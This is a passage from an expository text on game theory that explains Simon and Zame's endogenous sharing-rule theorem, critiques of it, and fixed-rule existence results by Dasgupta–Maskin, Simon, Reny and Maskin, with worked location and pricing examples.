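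No other split gives an equilibrium. If s is below 0.8, the argument for the equal split still applies. If s is above 0.8, shop 1 should always locate at the border, and shop 2 then wants to be as close to the border as possible without being on it.

The split (0.8, 0.2) can naturally be interpreted as customers on each side of the border using the shop licensed for their side. Every customer is equally far from both shops, and so is indifferent between them. In Simon and Zame's original version, as Bich and Laraki describe it, two psychologists choose offices on a highway of length 4. One must stay in the Californian part, which has length 3, and the other in Oregon. The solution gives them 3 and 1, instead of the 2 each they would get from an equal split.

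### The theorem

A *payoff correspondence* U assigns to each action profile x a set U(x) of possible payoff vectors, and each vector lists one payoff for every player. A *selection* picks one vector from each set. Simon and Zame's theorem is:

*Suppose a game has finitely many players, each action set is a compact metric space, and the payoff correspondence is bounded and upper hemicontinuous, with non-empty, convex and compact values. Then the correspondence has a measurable selection for which the game has a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies.*

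A metric space is a set with a distance between any two of its points. The interval [0, 1] with the usual distance is a compact metric space. The values of U are non-empty if every profile x has at least one possible payoff vector, compact if each set U(x) is closed and bounded, and convex if every weighted average of two payoff vectors possible at a profile is also possible there. A selection is measurable if it is regular enough for expected payoffs to exist.

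A correspondence is bounded if a single number exceeds the size of every possible payoff. A bounded correspondence with closed values is *upper hemicontinuous* if its graph is closed, meaning that if profiles xₙ tend to x, and payoffs vₙ that are possible at xₙ tend to v, then v is possible at x. The set of possible payoffs can therefore suddenly grow at a tie but can't suddenly shrink. In the location game, the payoffs (0.795, 0.205), (0.7995, 0.2005) and so on tend to (0.8, 0.2), so (0.8, 0.2) must be possible at the tie. A model that allows only an equal split there violates this condition, so the theorem does not apply to it.

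It also matters that payoffs are bounded. Suppose a person chooses a number x from 0 to 1 and receives 1/(1 − x) if x is below 1. No finite payoff at x = 1 gives this person a best choice.

We can turn any ordinary game with bounded, measurable payoffs on compact metric action sets into a payoff correspondence that meets these conditions. At each profile, we add to the original payoff vector all limits of payoff vectors at nearby profiles, and then all weighted averages of these vectors. In the location game with an equal split, the possible payoffs at the tie run from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.2). The theorem would also apply if we allowed every division of the customers, from (0, 1) to (1, 0).

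Wherever the original payoffs are continuous, the enlarged set contains only the original payoff vector, so a selection can't change the payoffs there. If they are continuous everywhere, the original payoffs are the only selection, and the theorem reduces to Glicksberg's. Bich and Laraki add that if the players' total payoff is continuous, every selection leaves that total unchanged. The rule then only divides a fixed amount among the players, which explains the name "sharing rule".

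In 2002, Jackson, Simon, Swinkels and Zame extended the theorem to games in which players have private information. *Dynamic Games with (Almost) Perfect Information* (He and Sun, 2019) proves a version with random sharing rules for games played in stages.

### From finite games to a rule

The proof constructs the rule from equilibria of finite games. It starts with any measurable selection u, such as the original payoffs, and restricts the players to finite sets of actions that fill the action spaces more and more densely. By Nash's theorem, each finite game has an equilibrium mₙ. Because the action spaces are compact, the sets of mixed strategies are compact under weak convergence, so some subsequence of these equilibria converges to a profile m.

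In the location game, the equilibrium is (0.79, 0.80) if the shops must choose whole hundredths, and (0.799, 0.800) if they must choose whole thousandths. The limit m has both shops at 0.8, so it no longer shows that shop 1 was always slightly to the left.

To keep this information, the proof also tracks where the players' payoffs come from. For each set F of action profiles, let

νₙ(F) = ∫_F u dmₙ.

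This vector is the part of each player's expected payoff that comes from profiles in F. In the location game on the grid of hundredths, ν is concentrated at (0.79, 0.80), where its value is (0.795, 0.205). These payoff-weighted measures also have a convergent subsequence, and in this game the limit ν assigns (0.8, 0.2) to the tie.

The next step recovers a rule from m and ν. Because payoffs are bounded, a set with probability zero under m contributes nothing to ν. The Radon–Nikodym theorem, a standard result about measures, then gives a function q, called a density, that satisfies

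ν(F) = ∫_F q dm for every F.

At a profile with positive probability under m, q is the payoff contribution divided by that probability. In the location game, q is (0.8, 0.2) divided by 1, which is the split we found above.

The density q(x) must also be a possible payoff at each profile x, and the proof needs U(x) to be convex for this. Roughly, q(x) is a limit of average payoffs over shrinking neighbourhoods of x. Profiles with different payoffs may converge to x, so the limit may be an average that differs from the payoff at any one of them. Convexity ensures that U(x) contains this average.

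We can see such an average in the Sion–Wolfe game. In equilibrium on a common grid of hundredths, player 1 plays 0.49 with probability 1/5, and player 2 plays 0.49 and 0.50 with probability 1/5 each. In the limit, 0.49 becomes 1/2. The profile (1/2, 1/2) therefore combines (0.49, 0.49), where player 1 receives 0, with (0.49, 0.50), where player 1 receives −1. Each has probability 1/25, so the density for player 1 is

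(0 × 1/25 − 1 × 1/25)/(2/25) = −1/2.

No pair of actions gives a payoff of −1/2 in the original game. The same calculation gives player 1 a payoff of −1/2 at (0, 1/2) and 1 at (1/2, 1). With these payoffs at the three ties, the limit strategies are an equilibrium. Player 2 now plays 1/2 with probability 2/5 and 1 with probability 3/5, so player 1 earns 2/5 × (−1/2) + 3/5 = 0.4 by playing 0. Player 1 also earns 0.4 by playing 1/2 or 1, and no action earns more.

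### Adjusting the rule for deviations

The density gives the players the correct expected payoffs, but some deviation might still be profitable. An action is *tempting* for player i if it would earn them more than their equilibrium payoff when the others play their limit strategies and q determines the payoffs.

Player i's limit strategy gives the set of tempting actions probability zero. If that probability were positive, player i would be playing actions close to the tempting ones in the finite games. In a fine enough finite game, player i could then gain by playing only those nearby actions, which is impossible because mₙ is an equilibrium.

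Tempting actions may still exist, because m and ν do not determine q at profiles that have probability zero. Wherever exactly one player chooses a tempting action, the proof replaces q with the possible payoff vector that is worst for that player. This changes neither the equilibrium payoffs nor the payoffs from other deviations, because the players choose tempting actions with probability zero.

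Suppose a tempting action were still profitable after this change. By upper hemicontinuity, the worst possible payoffs at nearby profiles can't be much lower, so a nearby action would be profitable in a fine enough finite game, again a contradiction. So m is an equilibrium under the adjusted rule, which completes the proof.

A one-player game that Bich and Laraki use for another purpose shows how drastic the adjustment can be. The player chooses a number from 0 to 1 and receives 1 for choosing exactly 1, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the finite sets always leave out the number 1. Every available choice then gives 0, so every choice is an equilibrium, and the limit of these choices could be 0.3. The player would gain by switching from 0.3 to 1, so the adjusted rule reduces the payoff for choosing 1 from 1 to 0, which makes 0.3 an equilibrium choice.

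### Some rule, but not any rule

Simon and Zame obtain the rule and the strategies from the same limit, so a modeller can't fix the rule first and then use the theorem to find strategies for it. No proof could allow this in general, since the location game has an equilibrium under only one split. Existence under a given rule requires different conditions, such as Reny's better-reply security. Carmona and Podczeck (2018), in *The conditions in the existence results for discontinuous games*, show that neither Reny's conditions nor Simon and Zame's imply the other.

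The theorem also does not determine a unique rule. In the Sion–Wolfe game, both the rule and the value depend on which player's grids come closer to 1/2.

It is less clear whether the rule ever has to average payoffs. *Nash equilibrium and generalized integration for infinite normal form games* (Stinchcombe, 2005) lists as an open question whether a mixed solution always exists when the rule can use only limits of nearby payoffs, without averaging them.

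Bich and Laraki prove that averages are unnecessary for pure strategies in *quasiconcave* games. When actions lie on an interval, a game is quasiconcave if no player's payoff falls and then rises again as their own action increases. Every quasiconcave game with compact, convex action sets and bounded payoffs has a tie-breaking rule under which some profile of single actions is an equilibrium and the payoff at every profile is a limit of original payoffs. The location game is one such game.

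This settled a question that Jackson and his co-authors had left open. But it does not imply Simon and Zame's theorem, because applying it to the mixed extension gives a rule that assigns a payoff to each profile of mixed strategies, and that payoff need not be an average of payoffs from actions.

### What the rule can stand for

Simon and Zame describe a sharing rule as a summary of what agents outside the model do. In the location game, these agents are the customers, who are indifferent between the two shops. In an auction, the agent might be a seller who chooses how to break ties. Bich and Laraki (2017), in *Externalities in Economies with Endogenous Sharing Rules*, suggest reading a solution of this kind as a choice of auction rules together with an equilibrium of the resulting auction.

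Their paper also applies sharing rules to markets, where a selection can change a consumer's preferences. For example, two consumers each own one unit of each of two goods. Each consumer's utility is the total quantity they consume, plus 1 if that total exceeds 2 units. A total of exactly 2 units is worth somewhere between 2 and 3.

If the prices of the two goods differ, both consumers want more of the cheaper good than exists. If the prices are equal, each can afford exactly 2 units. Suppose each unit of the first good is worth 1.5 and each unit of the second is worth 1 when a consumer has 2 units in total. Each consumer then wants 2 units of the first good, but only 2 exist, so the market has no equilibrium. If instead a total of 2 units never earns any of the bonus, both consumers are content to keep what they own at equal prices.

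This rule is harder to justify than the one for the two shops. A customer who is indifferent between shops can go to either, but a consumer either values a bundle at 3 or doesn't.

Bich and Laraki also consider players who don't know what they would receive at a tie. In one of their games, player 1 chooses x and player 2 chooses y, both from 0 to 1. Player 1 receives 1 − x(1 − y), and player 2 receives 1 − (1 − x − y)², except that at x = 0, y = 1 player 1 may receive either −1 or 1. Player 2's best response is 1 − x. If y is below 1, player 1's best response is 0. So the only possible equilibrium in single actions is x = 0, y = 1.

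At that profile, player 1 might receive −1, while any x above 0 would guarantee a payoff of 1. A player who prefers an action that is never worse and sometimes better would therefore choose an x above 0. If the rule gives player 1 a payoff of 1 at the tie, player 1 no longer has a reason to move. This solution describes behaviour only if player 1 is confident that the favourable rule will apply.

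### If the game already has a rule

Khan and colleagues object that a new tie-breaking rule makes a different game. They are right about, for example, an auction whose seller has announced a coin toss to settle ties. The theorem does not directly address this objection, because Simon and Zame designed their approach for problems that leave the rule open.

Bich and Laraki give a partial answer. They define an *approximate equilibrium* as the limit of a sequence of ε-equilibria and their payoffs as ε goes to zero. They prove that every approximate equilibrium is an equilibrium under some sharing rule, with the same payoffs. The proof follows Simon and Zame's, but starts from ε-equilibria of the original game instead of equilibria of finite games.

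In the location game with an equal split, suppose shop 1 chooses 0.8 − δ and shop 2 chooses 0.8. Shop 1 gets 0.8 − δ/2 and could gain less than δ/2 by moving, while shop 2 can't gain at all. As δ shrinks to 0, the payoffs tend to (0.8, 0.2). The solution with both shops at the border is therefore a good summary of near-optimal play even when customers split equally at a tie, although shop 1 actually stays slightly to the left of the border.

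The result also applies to a pricing game that Bich and Laraki take from Hoernig. Two firms set prices, customers buy 1 − p units at the lower price p, and any firm that sells something pays a fixed cost, say 0.16. Hoernig showed that this game has no equilibrium, even in mixed strategies, if the firms split the market equally when their prices are the same.

At a price of 0.20, one firm serving the whole market takes in 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16 and breaks even. If two firms share the market, each takes in 0.08 and loses 0.08. But if one firm gets the whole market when prices tie, both charging 0.20 is an equilibrium with zero profits, because a firm would lose money by charging less and sell nothing by charging more.

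Under equal sharing, the firms can get close to this outcome by charging 0.20 and 0.21. The cheaper firm could gain only about 0.006 by raising its price to just under 0.21.

The converse of Bich and Laraki's result is false. The Sion–Wolfe game has solutions with sharing rules but no approximate equilibrium, because it has no ε-equilibria for small ε. Its sharing-rule solutions therefore can't describe near-optimal play in the original game. When a game's tie-breaking rule is fixed, we should check that ε-equilibria of the original game converge to a sharing-rule solution before relying on it.

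### Coordination hidden in the rule

Stinchcombe and Khan and colleagues raise the less obvious problem that payoffs at a tie may require the players to coordinate in a way that independent players can't. The following game, invented for illustration, shows how this can happen.

Two players choose numbers from 0 to 1. If both numbers are below 1/2, player 1 gets 2 and player 2 gets 1. If both are above 1/2, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets 2. If the numbers are on opposite sides of 1/2, both players get 0. These rules don't specify which side the number 1/2 belongs to.

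If both players choose 1/2, the possible payoffs include (2, 1), (1, 2), (0, 0) and all their averages. A tie-breaking rule can therefore give each player 1.5, the average of (2, 1) and (1, 2). Players choosing numbers close to 1/2 could get this average only if they were always on the same side of 1/2, with each side equally likely. If each player tossed a separate coin to choose a side, they would be on opposite sides half the time and average only 0.75 each.

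Stinchcombe illustrates the problem with a less convincing example, a game in which the players name large whole numbers. If one player's number is higher by exactly one, that player gets about 8 and the other about 4. Independent players can produce an average of these payoffs in which each is sometimes ahead, although Stinchcombe argues that they can't. If one player always names 1000 and the other tosses a coin to choose between 999 and 1001, each gets about 6 on average.

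Sharing rules can also be inconsistent about deviations. In the invented game, suppose both players get 0 whenever at least one of them chooses 1/2. Both choosing 1/2 is then an equilibrium, but player 2's choice of 1/2 counts as above 1/2 if player 1 moves below 1/2, and as below 1/2 if player 1 moves above.

A consistent rule would eliminate this equilibrium. Suppose player 2's choice of 1/2 counted as below 1/2 with a fixed probability p. Player 1 could then earn 2p by choosing a lower number or 1 − p by choosing a higher one, and one of these is always at least 2/3. The game doesn't need a special rule to have an equilibrium, since both players choosing 0.3 is one whatever happens at 1/2.

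Stinchcombe shows that one can avoid such coordination by constructing solutions from finite games that eventually include every action. The payoffs at each tie are then limits of what players can achieve by randomising independently near it. Khan and colleagues instead keep the original payoffs and allow finitely additive strategies.

### Strictly dominated actions

A sharing rule can even support an action that no sensible player would choose. In an example by Stinchcombe, two players choose numbers s₁ and s₂ from 0 to 1, and their payoffs are:

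| Player 1's choice | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| s₁ = 0 | 2 | 2 − s₂ |
| s₁ > 0 | s₁ | s₂ |

Player 1 gets 2 by choosing 0 and at most 1 by choosing anything else. Player 2 therefore expects player 1 to choose 0, and chooses 0 too. This is the only equilibrium, and each player gets 2.

The payoffs jump at s₁ = 0. As s₁ falls towards 0, the payoffs tend to (0, s₂), so the theorem's conditions make (0, s₂) a possible payoff vector at s₁ = 0. If the rule selects it for every s₂, the payoffs become (s₁, s₂) everywhere. Both players then choose 1 and get 1 each. This is a sharing-rule solution, even though choosing 1 is strictly dominated for player 1 in the original game, where choosing 0 gives player 1 twice the payoff whatever player 2 does.

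We can't avoid this by keeping only the original payoffs at s₁ = 0, even if they were never in doubt, because the correspondence would then no longer be upper hemicontinuous. The theorem treats a jump the same way whether it comes from an unresolved tie or is a real feature of the game.

The bad solution arises from finite games that leave out the action 0. If player 1 can choose only 0.01, 0.02, …, 1, the equilibrium is (1, 1), and finer grids without 0 don't change this. If the grid includes 0, the equilibrium is (0, 0). A dense grid is therefore not enough when payoffs are discontinuous, because leaving out a single action can change the equilibrium, however close the remaining actions are to it.

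Khan and colleagues adapt the example so that leaving out 0 matters for both players. Player 2 gets 2 by choosing 0 and s₂ otherwise. Player 1 gets s₁ by choosing a positive number. If player 1 chooses 0, player 1 gets 2 when player 2 also chooses 0 and nothing otherwise. The true equilibrium is again (0, 0), where each player gets 2. If player 2's grids leave out 0, the limit is (1, 1). If only player 1's grids leave out 0, the limit is (1, 0), with payoffs of 1 and 2.

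Stinchcombe's remedy is to use finite games that eventually include every action. The games form a generalised sequence, called a net, in which any finite list of actions is included from some stage on. An ordinary sequence of finite sets would reach only countably many of the actions in an interval. In both examples, 0 is then eventually available to both players, and the only limit is (0, 0).

Bich and Laraki exclude some of the bad solutions in another way. They prove that every game in Simon and Zame's setting has a sharing-rule solution in which each player gets at least as much as they can *secure*. A player can secure a payoff if some strategy guarantees almost that much in the original game, even when the others change their strategies slightly. In Stinchcombe's example, player 1 can secure 2 by choosing 0, so this requirement excludes (1, 1).

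In the adapted example, (1, 1) also fails, because player 2 can secure a payoff of 2. But (1, 0) passes, because player 1's action 0 yields a payoff of 2 only if player 2 chooses exactly 0, so it does not secure that payoff. To exclude (1, 0), we need the stronger requirement that the finite games eventually include every action. Bich and Laraki also use this requirement to construct their solutions.

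These examples show that Simon and Zame's definition admits too many solutions, but the existence theorem still holds. A modeller who uses the theorem should ask which finite games lead to a given solution and whether those games leave out an action that matters.

### Continuous approximations

Another way to avoid missing actions is to keep the full action sets and smooth the payoffs. In *Equilibria for discontinuous noncooperative games*, Balder replaces Simon and Zame's finite games with continuous ones, which give more precise information about the limit.

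For the two shops, suppose the customers' behaviour changes gradually when the shops are less than 0.01 apart. As the distance d falls from 0.01 to 0, the division of customers moves in a straight line from the nearest-shop split to an equal split. Payoffs are now continuous, so Glicksberg's theorem applies. Shop 2 still does best at 0.8. If shop 1 is a distance d below 0.01 from it, shop 1 gets

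0.5 + (d/0.01)(0.3 − d/2),

which increases with d. At distances above 0.01, shop 1 gets 0.8 − d/2, which decreases with d. Shop 1 therefore locates at 0.79 and gets 0.795. As the smoothed region shrinks, both shops end up at the border with payoffs of 0.8 and 0.2.

The corresponding closure result covers sequences of equilibria of approximating games, including some games whose action sets aren't compact. Under its conditions, the limit strategies form an equilibrium for some sharing rule, and the approximating games help identify that rule. Simon and Zame's theorem follows from this result.

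Smoothing also gives the right answer in Stinchcombe's example. Let both players' payoffs keep their original values at s₁ = 0 and change linearly between there and s₁ = 0.01. Player 1 still gets 2 by choosing 0 and less by choosing any other number, so player 2 still chooses 0. Every smoothed game has the equilibrium (0, 0), and so does the limit.

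## Fixed tie-breaking rules under which an equilibrium exists

A seller who has announced that a coin toss will break ties cannot use a rule found as part of the solution, and so needs to know whether the auction has an equilibrium under the coin toss. *The Existence of Equilibrium in Discontinuous Economic Games, 1* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1982; published as a journal article in 1986) gave conditions on payoffs that guarantee an equilibrium in mixed strategies. According to Reny, the result covered so many important games that economists took up the subject at once.

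### Dasgupta and Maskin's conditions

Suppose that finitely many players each choose from a closed, bounded interval, and that payoffs are bounded. The game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies if it also meets three conditions:

- *The jumps lie on a thin set.* A player's payoff may jump only where that player's action x and some other player's action y satisfy y = f(x), for one of finitely many continuous, one-to-one functions f. Two firms charging the same price is one such case (y = x).
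- *The sum of payoffs is upper semicontinuous.* A tie may divide the players' total payoff differently, but it may not destroy any of it.
- *Each payoff is weakly lower semicontinuous in the player's own action.* For every action z there is a weight λ between 0 and 1 such that, whatever the others do,

λ × (payoff just below z) + (1 − λ) × (payoff just above z) ≥ payoff at z.

The last condition means that a player can always avoid z with almost no loss of payoff, by moving slightly down with probability λ and slightly up otherwise. The probability λ may depend on z but not on what the other players do. At an endpoint of the interval, the player can only move inwards.

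The pricing game with two identical shops meets all three conditions. The shops' total income is the lower price, which varies continuously with the two prices. In a tie at price p, a shop earns at most p, and it could earn almost p by charging slightly less. Both facts hold whether the customer tosses a coin or always prefers one of the shops, so the theorem applies under either rule.

The conditions are more restrictive in the location game with a border at 0.8. The two shops' payoffs always total 1. Shop 1 can get almost 0.8 by moving slightly away from the border, and shop 2 can get almost 0.2 in the same way. The conditions therefore limit their payoffs in a tie to at most 0.8 and 0.2, so only the split (0.8, 0.2) meets them. It is also the only split with which the game has an equilibrium.

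### What each condition contributes

Like Simon and Zame's later proof, Dasgupta and Maskin's starts from equilibria on finer and finer grids. Some subsequence of these equilibria converges weakly to a profile m, and the players' payoffs along it converge to numbers v₁, v₂ and so on. The proof must show that m is an equilibrium with these payoffs.

Suppose an action z would earn player i more than vᵢ against the others' strategies in m. If player i's payoff at z jumped only with probability zero, actions close to z would earn nearly as much on a fine grid, and player i would have a profitable deviation. So some other player must have an atom at an action that makes player i's payoff jump at z. The other players have only countably many atoms, and because the jumps lie on a thin set, each atom causes a jump at only finitely many of player i's actions. Therefore, at most countably many actions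 earn player i more than vᵢ.

Weak lower semicontinuity rules out even these. If z earned more than vᵢ, so would every action in some short interval just below or just above z. An interval contains uncountably many actions, which contradicts the previous step.

No action earns player i more than vᵢ, so player i's strategy in m earns at most vᵢ. Because the sum of payoffs is upper semicontinuous, the players' total payoff in m is at least the sum of the vᵢ. So each player i gets exactly vᵢ, and since no deviation earns more, m is an equilibrium.

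Two one-player games from earlier sections show how the argument can fail. In the first, the player receives the number they choose, except that choosing 1 gives 0. The best choices on finer grids converge to 1, where the payoff drops to 0, so the sum of payoffs, here just the player's payoff, is not upper semicontinuous. In the second, only the number 1 gives a positive payoff. Choosing 1 is an equilibrium, but on a grid without 1 every choice gives 0, so the grid can't be used to find it. Weak lower semicontinuity fails here because the payoff drops to 0 when the player moves slightly away from 1.

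Under Dasgupta and Maskin's conditions, a limit of equilibria on finer and finer grids is always an equilibrium, even if the grids leave out some actions. Their theorem therefore also justifies approximating such games on a grid.

### Simon's weaker condition on totals

Simon (1987), the Leo Simon of Simon and Zame, generalised the theorem. He observed that the proof uses the condition on the sum only to stop a player's payoff from falling below vᵢ in the limit unless another's rises. It is therefore enough to assume that whenever one player's payoff jumps down in a limit, some other player's payoff jumps up, by any amount. If one player got less than vᵢ in m, another would have to get more than their own limit payoff, which the earlier steps rule out.

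Simon called this property "complementary discontinuities"; it is now usually called *reciprocal upper semicontinuity*. Reny illustrates it with a game in which both players get 0 unless both choose 1, in which case player 1 gets −2 and player 2 gets 1. The total payoff drops from 0 to −1 at the tie, but player 2 gains, so the game satisfies Simon's condition.

If the sum of payoffs is upper semicontinuous for single actions, it is also upper semicontinuous for mixed strategies. Simon's weaker condition, reciprocal upper semicontinuity, does not carry over in this way, so we have to check it directly for mixed strategies. Suppose player 1 loses 2 and player 2 gains 1 at one tie, and the roles are swapped at another. If each tie occurs half the time in the limit, both players lose 1/2 on average, which violates the condition.

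### Better-reply security

*On the Existence of Pure and Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibria* (Reny, 1999) gives the most influential later condition, which uses the payoffs a player can *secure*. A player can secure a payoff c at a strategy profile if one of their strategies earns at least c against the others' strategies in that profile and against all nearby strategies.

Take any profile x that is not an equilibrium. Let α be any list of payoffs that the players' payoffs approach along some sequence of profiles tending to x. A game is *better-reply secure* if, for every such x and α, some player i can secure more than αᵢ at x. Reny's theorem is:

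*Suppose that each player's strategy set is compact and convex, and that payoffs are bounded and quasiconcave in the player's own strategy. If the game is better-reply secure, it has an equilibrium in pure strategies.*

In the pricing game, suppose both shops charge 0.50. Their payoffs are then (0.25, 0.25). As both prices approach 0.50, however, the payoffs approach (0.50, 0) if shop 1 is always slightly cheaper and (0, 0.50) if shop 2 is. In each case, at least one shop gets 0.25 or less. That shop could secure 0.49 by charging 0.49, because it would still make the sale if its rival's price moved slightly.

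Which shop can gain depends on the sequence. If shop 1 charges 0.499 and shop 2 charges 0.50, only shop 2 gains by switching to 0.49. A condition requiring the same player to gain at every profile close to (0.50, 0.50) would exclude even this simple game.

Better-reply security follows from two properties that are often easier to check, reciprocal upper semicontinuity and *payoff security*. Payoff security means that at every profile each player can secure their current payoff, less any small amount. For example, a shop that makes the sale at 0.50 can secure almost 0.50 by cutting its price slightly.

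To see why the two properties are enough, suppose x is not an equilibrium. If α equals the payoffs at x, some player has a better reply and by payoff security can secure almost the payoff from that reply. If α differs from the payoffs at x, reciprocal upper semicontinuity implies that some player gets more at x than in α. That player can secure almost their payoff at x, and so more than their payoff in α.

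Neither property is enough alone, as Carmona shows with two games in pure strategies. In one, both players choose from [0, 1], payoffs are quasiconcave, and each player can secure their current payoff everywhere. Player 2's best response is 0 if player 1 chooses at most 1/2, and any number above 1/2 otherwise. Player 1's best response is 0 if player 2 chooses more than 1/2, and any number above 1/2 if player 2 chooses 0. The best responses therefore cycle, and the game has no pure equilibrium. Because payoffs take only the values 0, 1 and 2, some player can always gain at least 1 by deviating, so there is also no pure ε-equilibrium for any ε below 1.

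### A proof with finitely many deviations

In *Games with Discontinuous Payoffs*, McLennan, Monteiro and Tourky (2009) call Reny's original argument ingenious and involved. Reny's later review gives a much shorter argument for mixed strategies, by contradiction.

Suppose the game has no equilibrium, and take any profile m of mixed strategies. By better-reply security, at every possible limit of payoffs at m, some player gets less than they can secure. McLennan and colleagues show that this shortfall is at least some fixed positive margin across all these limits, because the limits form a compact set. We can therefore choose one strategy for each player such that, at every profile close to m, at least one player would gain by switching to the strategy chosen for them.

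Every profile has such a region around it. The set of mixed profiles is compact, so finitely many of these regions cover it. This gives each player a finite list of strategies, and at every profile some player would gain by switching to a strategy on their list.

If the players can choose only from their lists, the game is finite, so it has an equilibrium by Nash's theorem. A mixture of mixed strategies is itself a mixed strategy, so this equilibrium is also a profile in the original game. At that profile, nobody can gain by switching to a strategy on their list, which is a contradiction.

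Dasgupta and Maskin's theorem is a special case of Reny's. Under their conditions, a player can replace each action in a mixed strategy with a random one very close to it. Weak lower semicontinuity ensures that this barely lowers the player's payoff. The new strategy has no atoms, so the payoff no longer jumps when the others change their strategies slightly. The player can therefore secure almost their original payoff.

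Reny's theorem covers more games, but it gives less information about grids. For example, the one-player game in which only the number 1 wins the prize is better-reply secure, because the player can secure the full prize by choosing 1. But on a grid that leaves out 1, every choice wins nothing, so every choice is an equilibrium, even though the only equilibrium of the original game is to choose 1.

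### Why the conditions must hold for mixed strategies

We apply Reny's theorem to the mixed extension to prove that a mixed equilibrium exists. Each player's expected payoff is linear in their own probabilities, so it is automatically quasiconcave. However, the mixed extension may not be payoff secure, even if the original game is.

The Sion–Wolfe game shows the difference. Player 1 can secure a payoff of 1 against any single number below 1 by choosing 1, and against the number 1 by choosing 0. Player 2 can also secure at least their current payoff against any single number.

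Now suppose player 2 chooses 1/2 with probability 2/5 and 1 with probability 3/5. Player 1 earns 3/5 by choosing 0, but only 3/5 − 2/5 = 1/5 if player 2 moves the atom at 1/2 slightly down. Player 1 earns 2/5 by choosing 1. Player 1 could do better with a number between the moved atom and 1/2, but player 2 can make that gap as small as they like, so player 1 can secure no more than 2/5.

Checking every mixed profile in this way would be tedious. Monteiro and Page gave a test in 2007 that uses only single actions. A game is *uniformly payoff secure* if, for every action x of a player and every ε > 0, the player has a replacement action that earns at least what x earns against the others' actions, minus ε, even if the others then change their actions slightly. The same replacement must work whatever actions the others choose.

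If a game passes this test, its mixed extension is payoff secure, because a player can draw an action from their mixed strategy and play its replacement. An equilibrium exists if the sum of payoffs is also upper semicontinuous.

In the pricing game, the replacement for a price is a slightly lower price, whatever the rival charges. In the Sion–Wolfe game, player 1's action 0 has no replacement. Action 0 earns 1 against player 2's choice of 1, so the replacement must be below 1/2. Action 0 also earns 0 against 1/2, but any number below 1/2 earns −1 if player 2 moves from 1/2 to slightly below 1/2.

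### The conditions applied to five games

The table applies the conditions to the mixed extensions of five games with fixed tie-breaking rules. In the game invented earlier, player 1 wants to choose a number near 1/2 but different from player 2's.

| Game | Sum upper semicontinuous | Payoff secure | Better-reply secure | Has an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical shops | yes | yes | yes | yes |
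| Invented game | no | yes | no | no |
| Invented game with a payoff of 1 for player 1 at (1/2, 1/2) | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Sion–Wolfe | yes | no | no | no |
| Price competition with costs of 0 and 1 | no | yes | no | yes |

In the invented game, a tie lowers player 1's payoff by 1 and does not raise player 2's, so the sum of their payoffs falls. Player 1 can secure their current payoff by keeping the same action, since a small move by player 2 can break a tie but cannot create one. Better-reply security fails when both players choose 1/2, because the payoffs (1, 0) are a possible limit there, and player 1 can never get more than 1 or player 2 more than 0.

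If player 1 gets the full payoff at (1/2, 1/2), their payoff still drops at every other tie. If both players choose 0.30, player 1 gets −0.20 instead of 0.80, and player 2 still gains nothing. The sum condition and Simon's weaker version therefore both fail. But player 1 can now secure 1, the highest possible payoff, by choosing 1/2, whatever player 2 does. If player 1 is getting almost 1, they must be choosing numbers very close to 1/2. Player 2, whose highest payoff is 0, can then secure almost 0 by choosing 1/2 too. The game is therefore better-reply secure.

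Reny also reports a theorem about approximate equilibria that applies to the original version of this game. If the mixed extension is payoff secure, and the highest payoff each player can approach varies continuously with the others' strategies, the game has an ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0. In the invented game, player 1 can always approach a payoff of 1 by choosing a number close to 1/2 at which player 2 has no atom.

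The Sion–Wolfe game is zero-sum, so the players' payoffs sum to zero even at ties. It violates the conditions of Dasgupta and Maskin's theorem only at the ends of the interval. At most numbers, player 1 can escape a tie without changing the expected payoff by moving up or down with equal probability, because for each tie one direction gains 1 and the other loses 1. From 0, player 1 can only move up, which lowers player 1's payoff against a choice of 1/2 from 0 to −1.

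### When the inefficient firm wins the tie

Price competition between firm 1, with a cost of 0, and firm 2, with a cost of 1, fails the condition on the sum because a coin toss can give the sale to firm 2. If both firms charge 3, total profit is 3 when firm 1 makes the sale and 2 when firm 2 does, so it averages 2.5. If firm 1 charges slightly less than 3, total profit is almost 3.

At prices above 1, Simon's condition still holds, since a tie that hurts one firm helps the other. It fails at a price of 1, because the tie cuts firm 1's profit from 1 to 1/2 and firm 2 gains nothing from selling at cost. Better-reply security also fails there, because the payoffs (1, 0) are a possible limit when both firms charge 1, and neither firm can secure more.

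Blume's game has an equilibrium even though it fails all of these conditions, so none of them is necessary. The conditions rule out drops in payoffs at every strategy profile, including those the players avoid in equilibrium, such as the ties that almost never occur between Blume's firms.

Maskin's *The Existence of Equilibrium with Price-Setting Firms* (1986) showed how to handle such drops in total profit for a different class of costs. If firms produce before they know who will get the customers, each pays for its output whether it sells it or not. A tie then only moves revenue between firms, so Dasgupta and Maskin's theorem applies directly. If firms produce to order, a tie also moves production, and total profit can fall when some production goes to a less efficient firm.

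Dixon (1984) had proved in *The Existence of Mixed-Strategy Equilibria in a Price-Setting Oligopoly with Convex Costs* that an equilibrium exists when firms are identical. Splitting production equally between identical firms never costs more than having one of them produce everything, so this drop doesn't occur.

For firms that differ, Maskin temporarily changes the payoffs in a tie. At the earlier price of 3, a coin toss gives the firms 1.5 and 1, and winning outright would give them 3 and 2. Suppose we pay them 2.5 and 1.5 in a tie. The sum is now 4, more than the sale can yield, but the new payoffs are used only in the proof. The sum no longer drops at a tie, so the modified game has an equilibrium.

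Under the new rule, each firm still earns less in a tie than it would by charging slightly less than its rival. So in equilibrium, if one firm has an atom at a price where the tie-breaking rule matters, the other won't charge that price. Such ties then have probability zero, and restoring the original rule changes neither firm's equilibrium payoff. Restoring it also makes no deviation more attractive, because neither firm earns more in a tie under the original rule than under the new one.

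Maskin assumes that each firm's marginal cost rises with output, so his theorem does not cover the example with constant costs of 0 and 1. His method fails there at a price of exactly 1. Firm 2 earns nothing at that price whether or not it sells, so the total avoids a drop only if firm 1 receives the full profit of 1 in a tie. Firm 1 then has no reason to avoid the tie, and both firms charging 1 is an equilibrium of the modified game, but not under a coin toss. Allison and Lepore remove the problem by changing the rule, since they assume that such a tie goes to the firm that prefers winning.

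### Later generalisations

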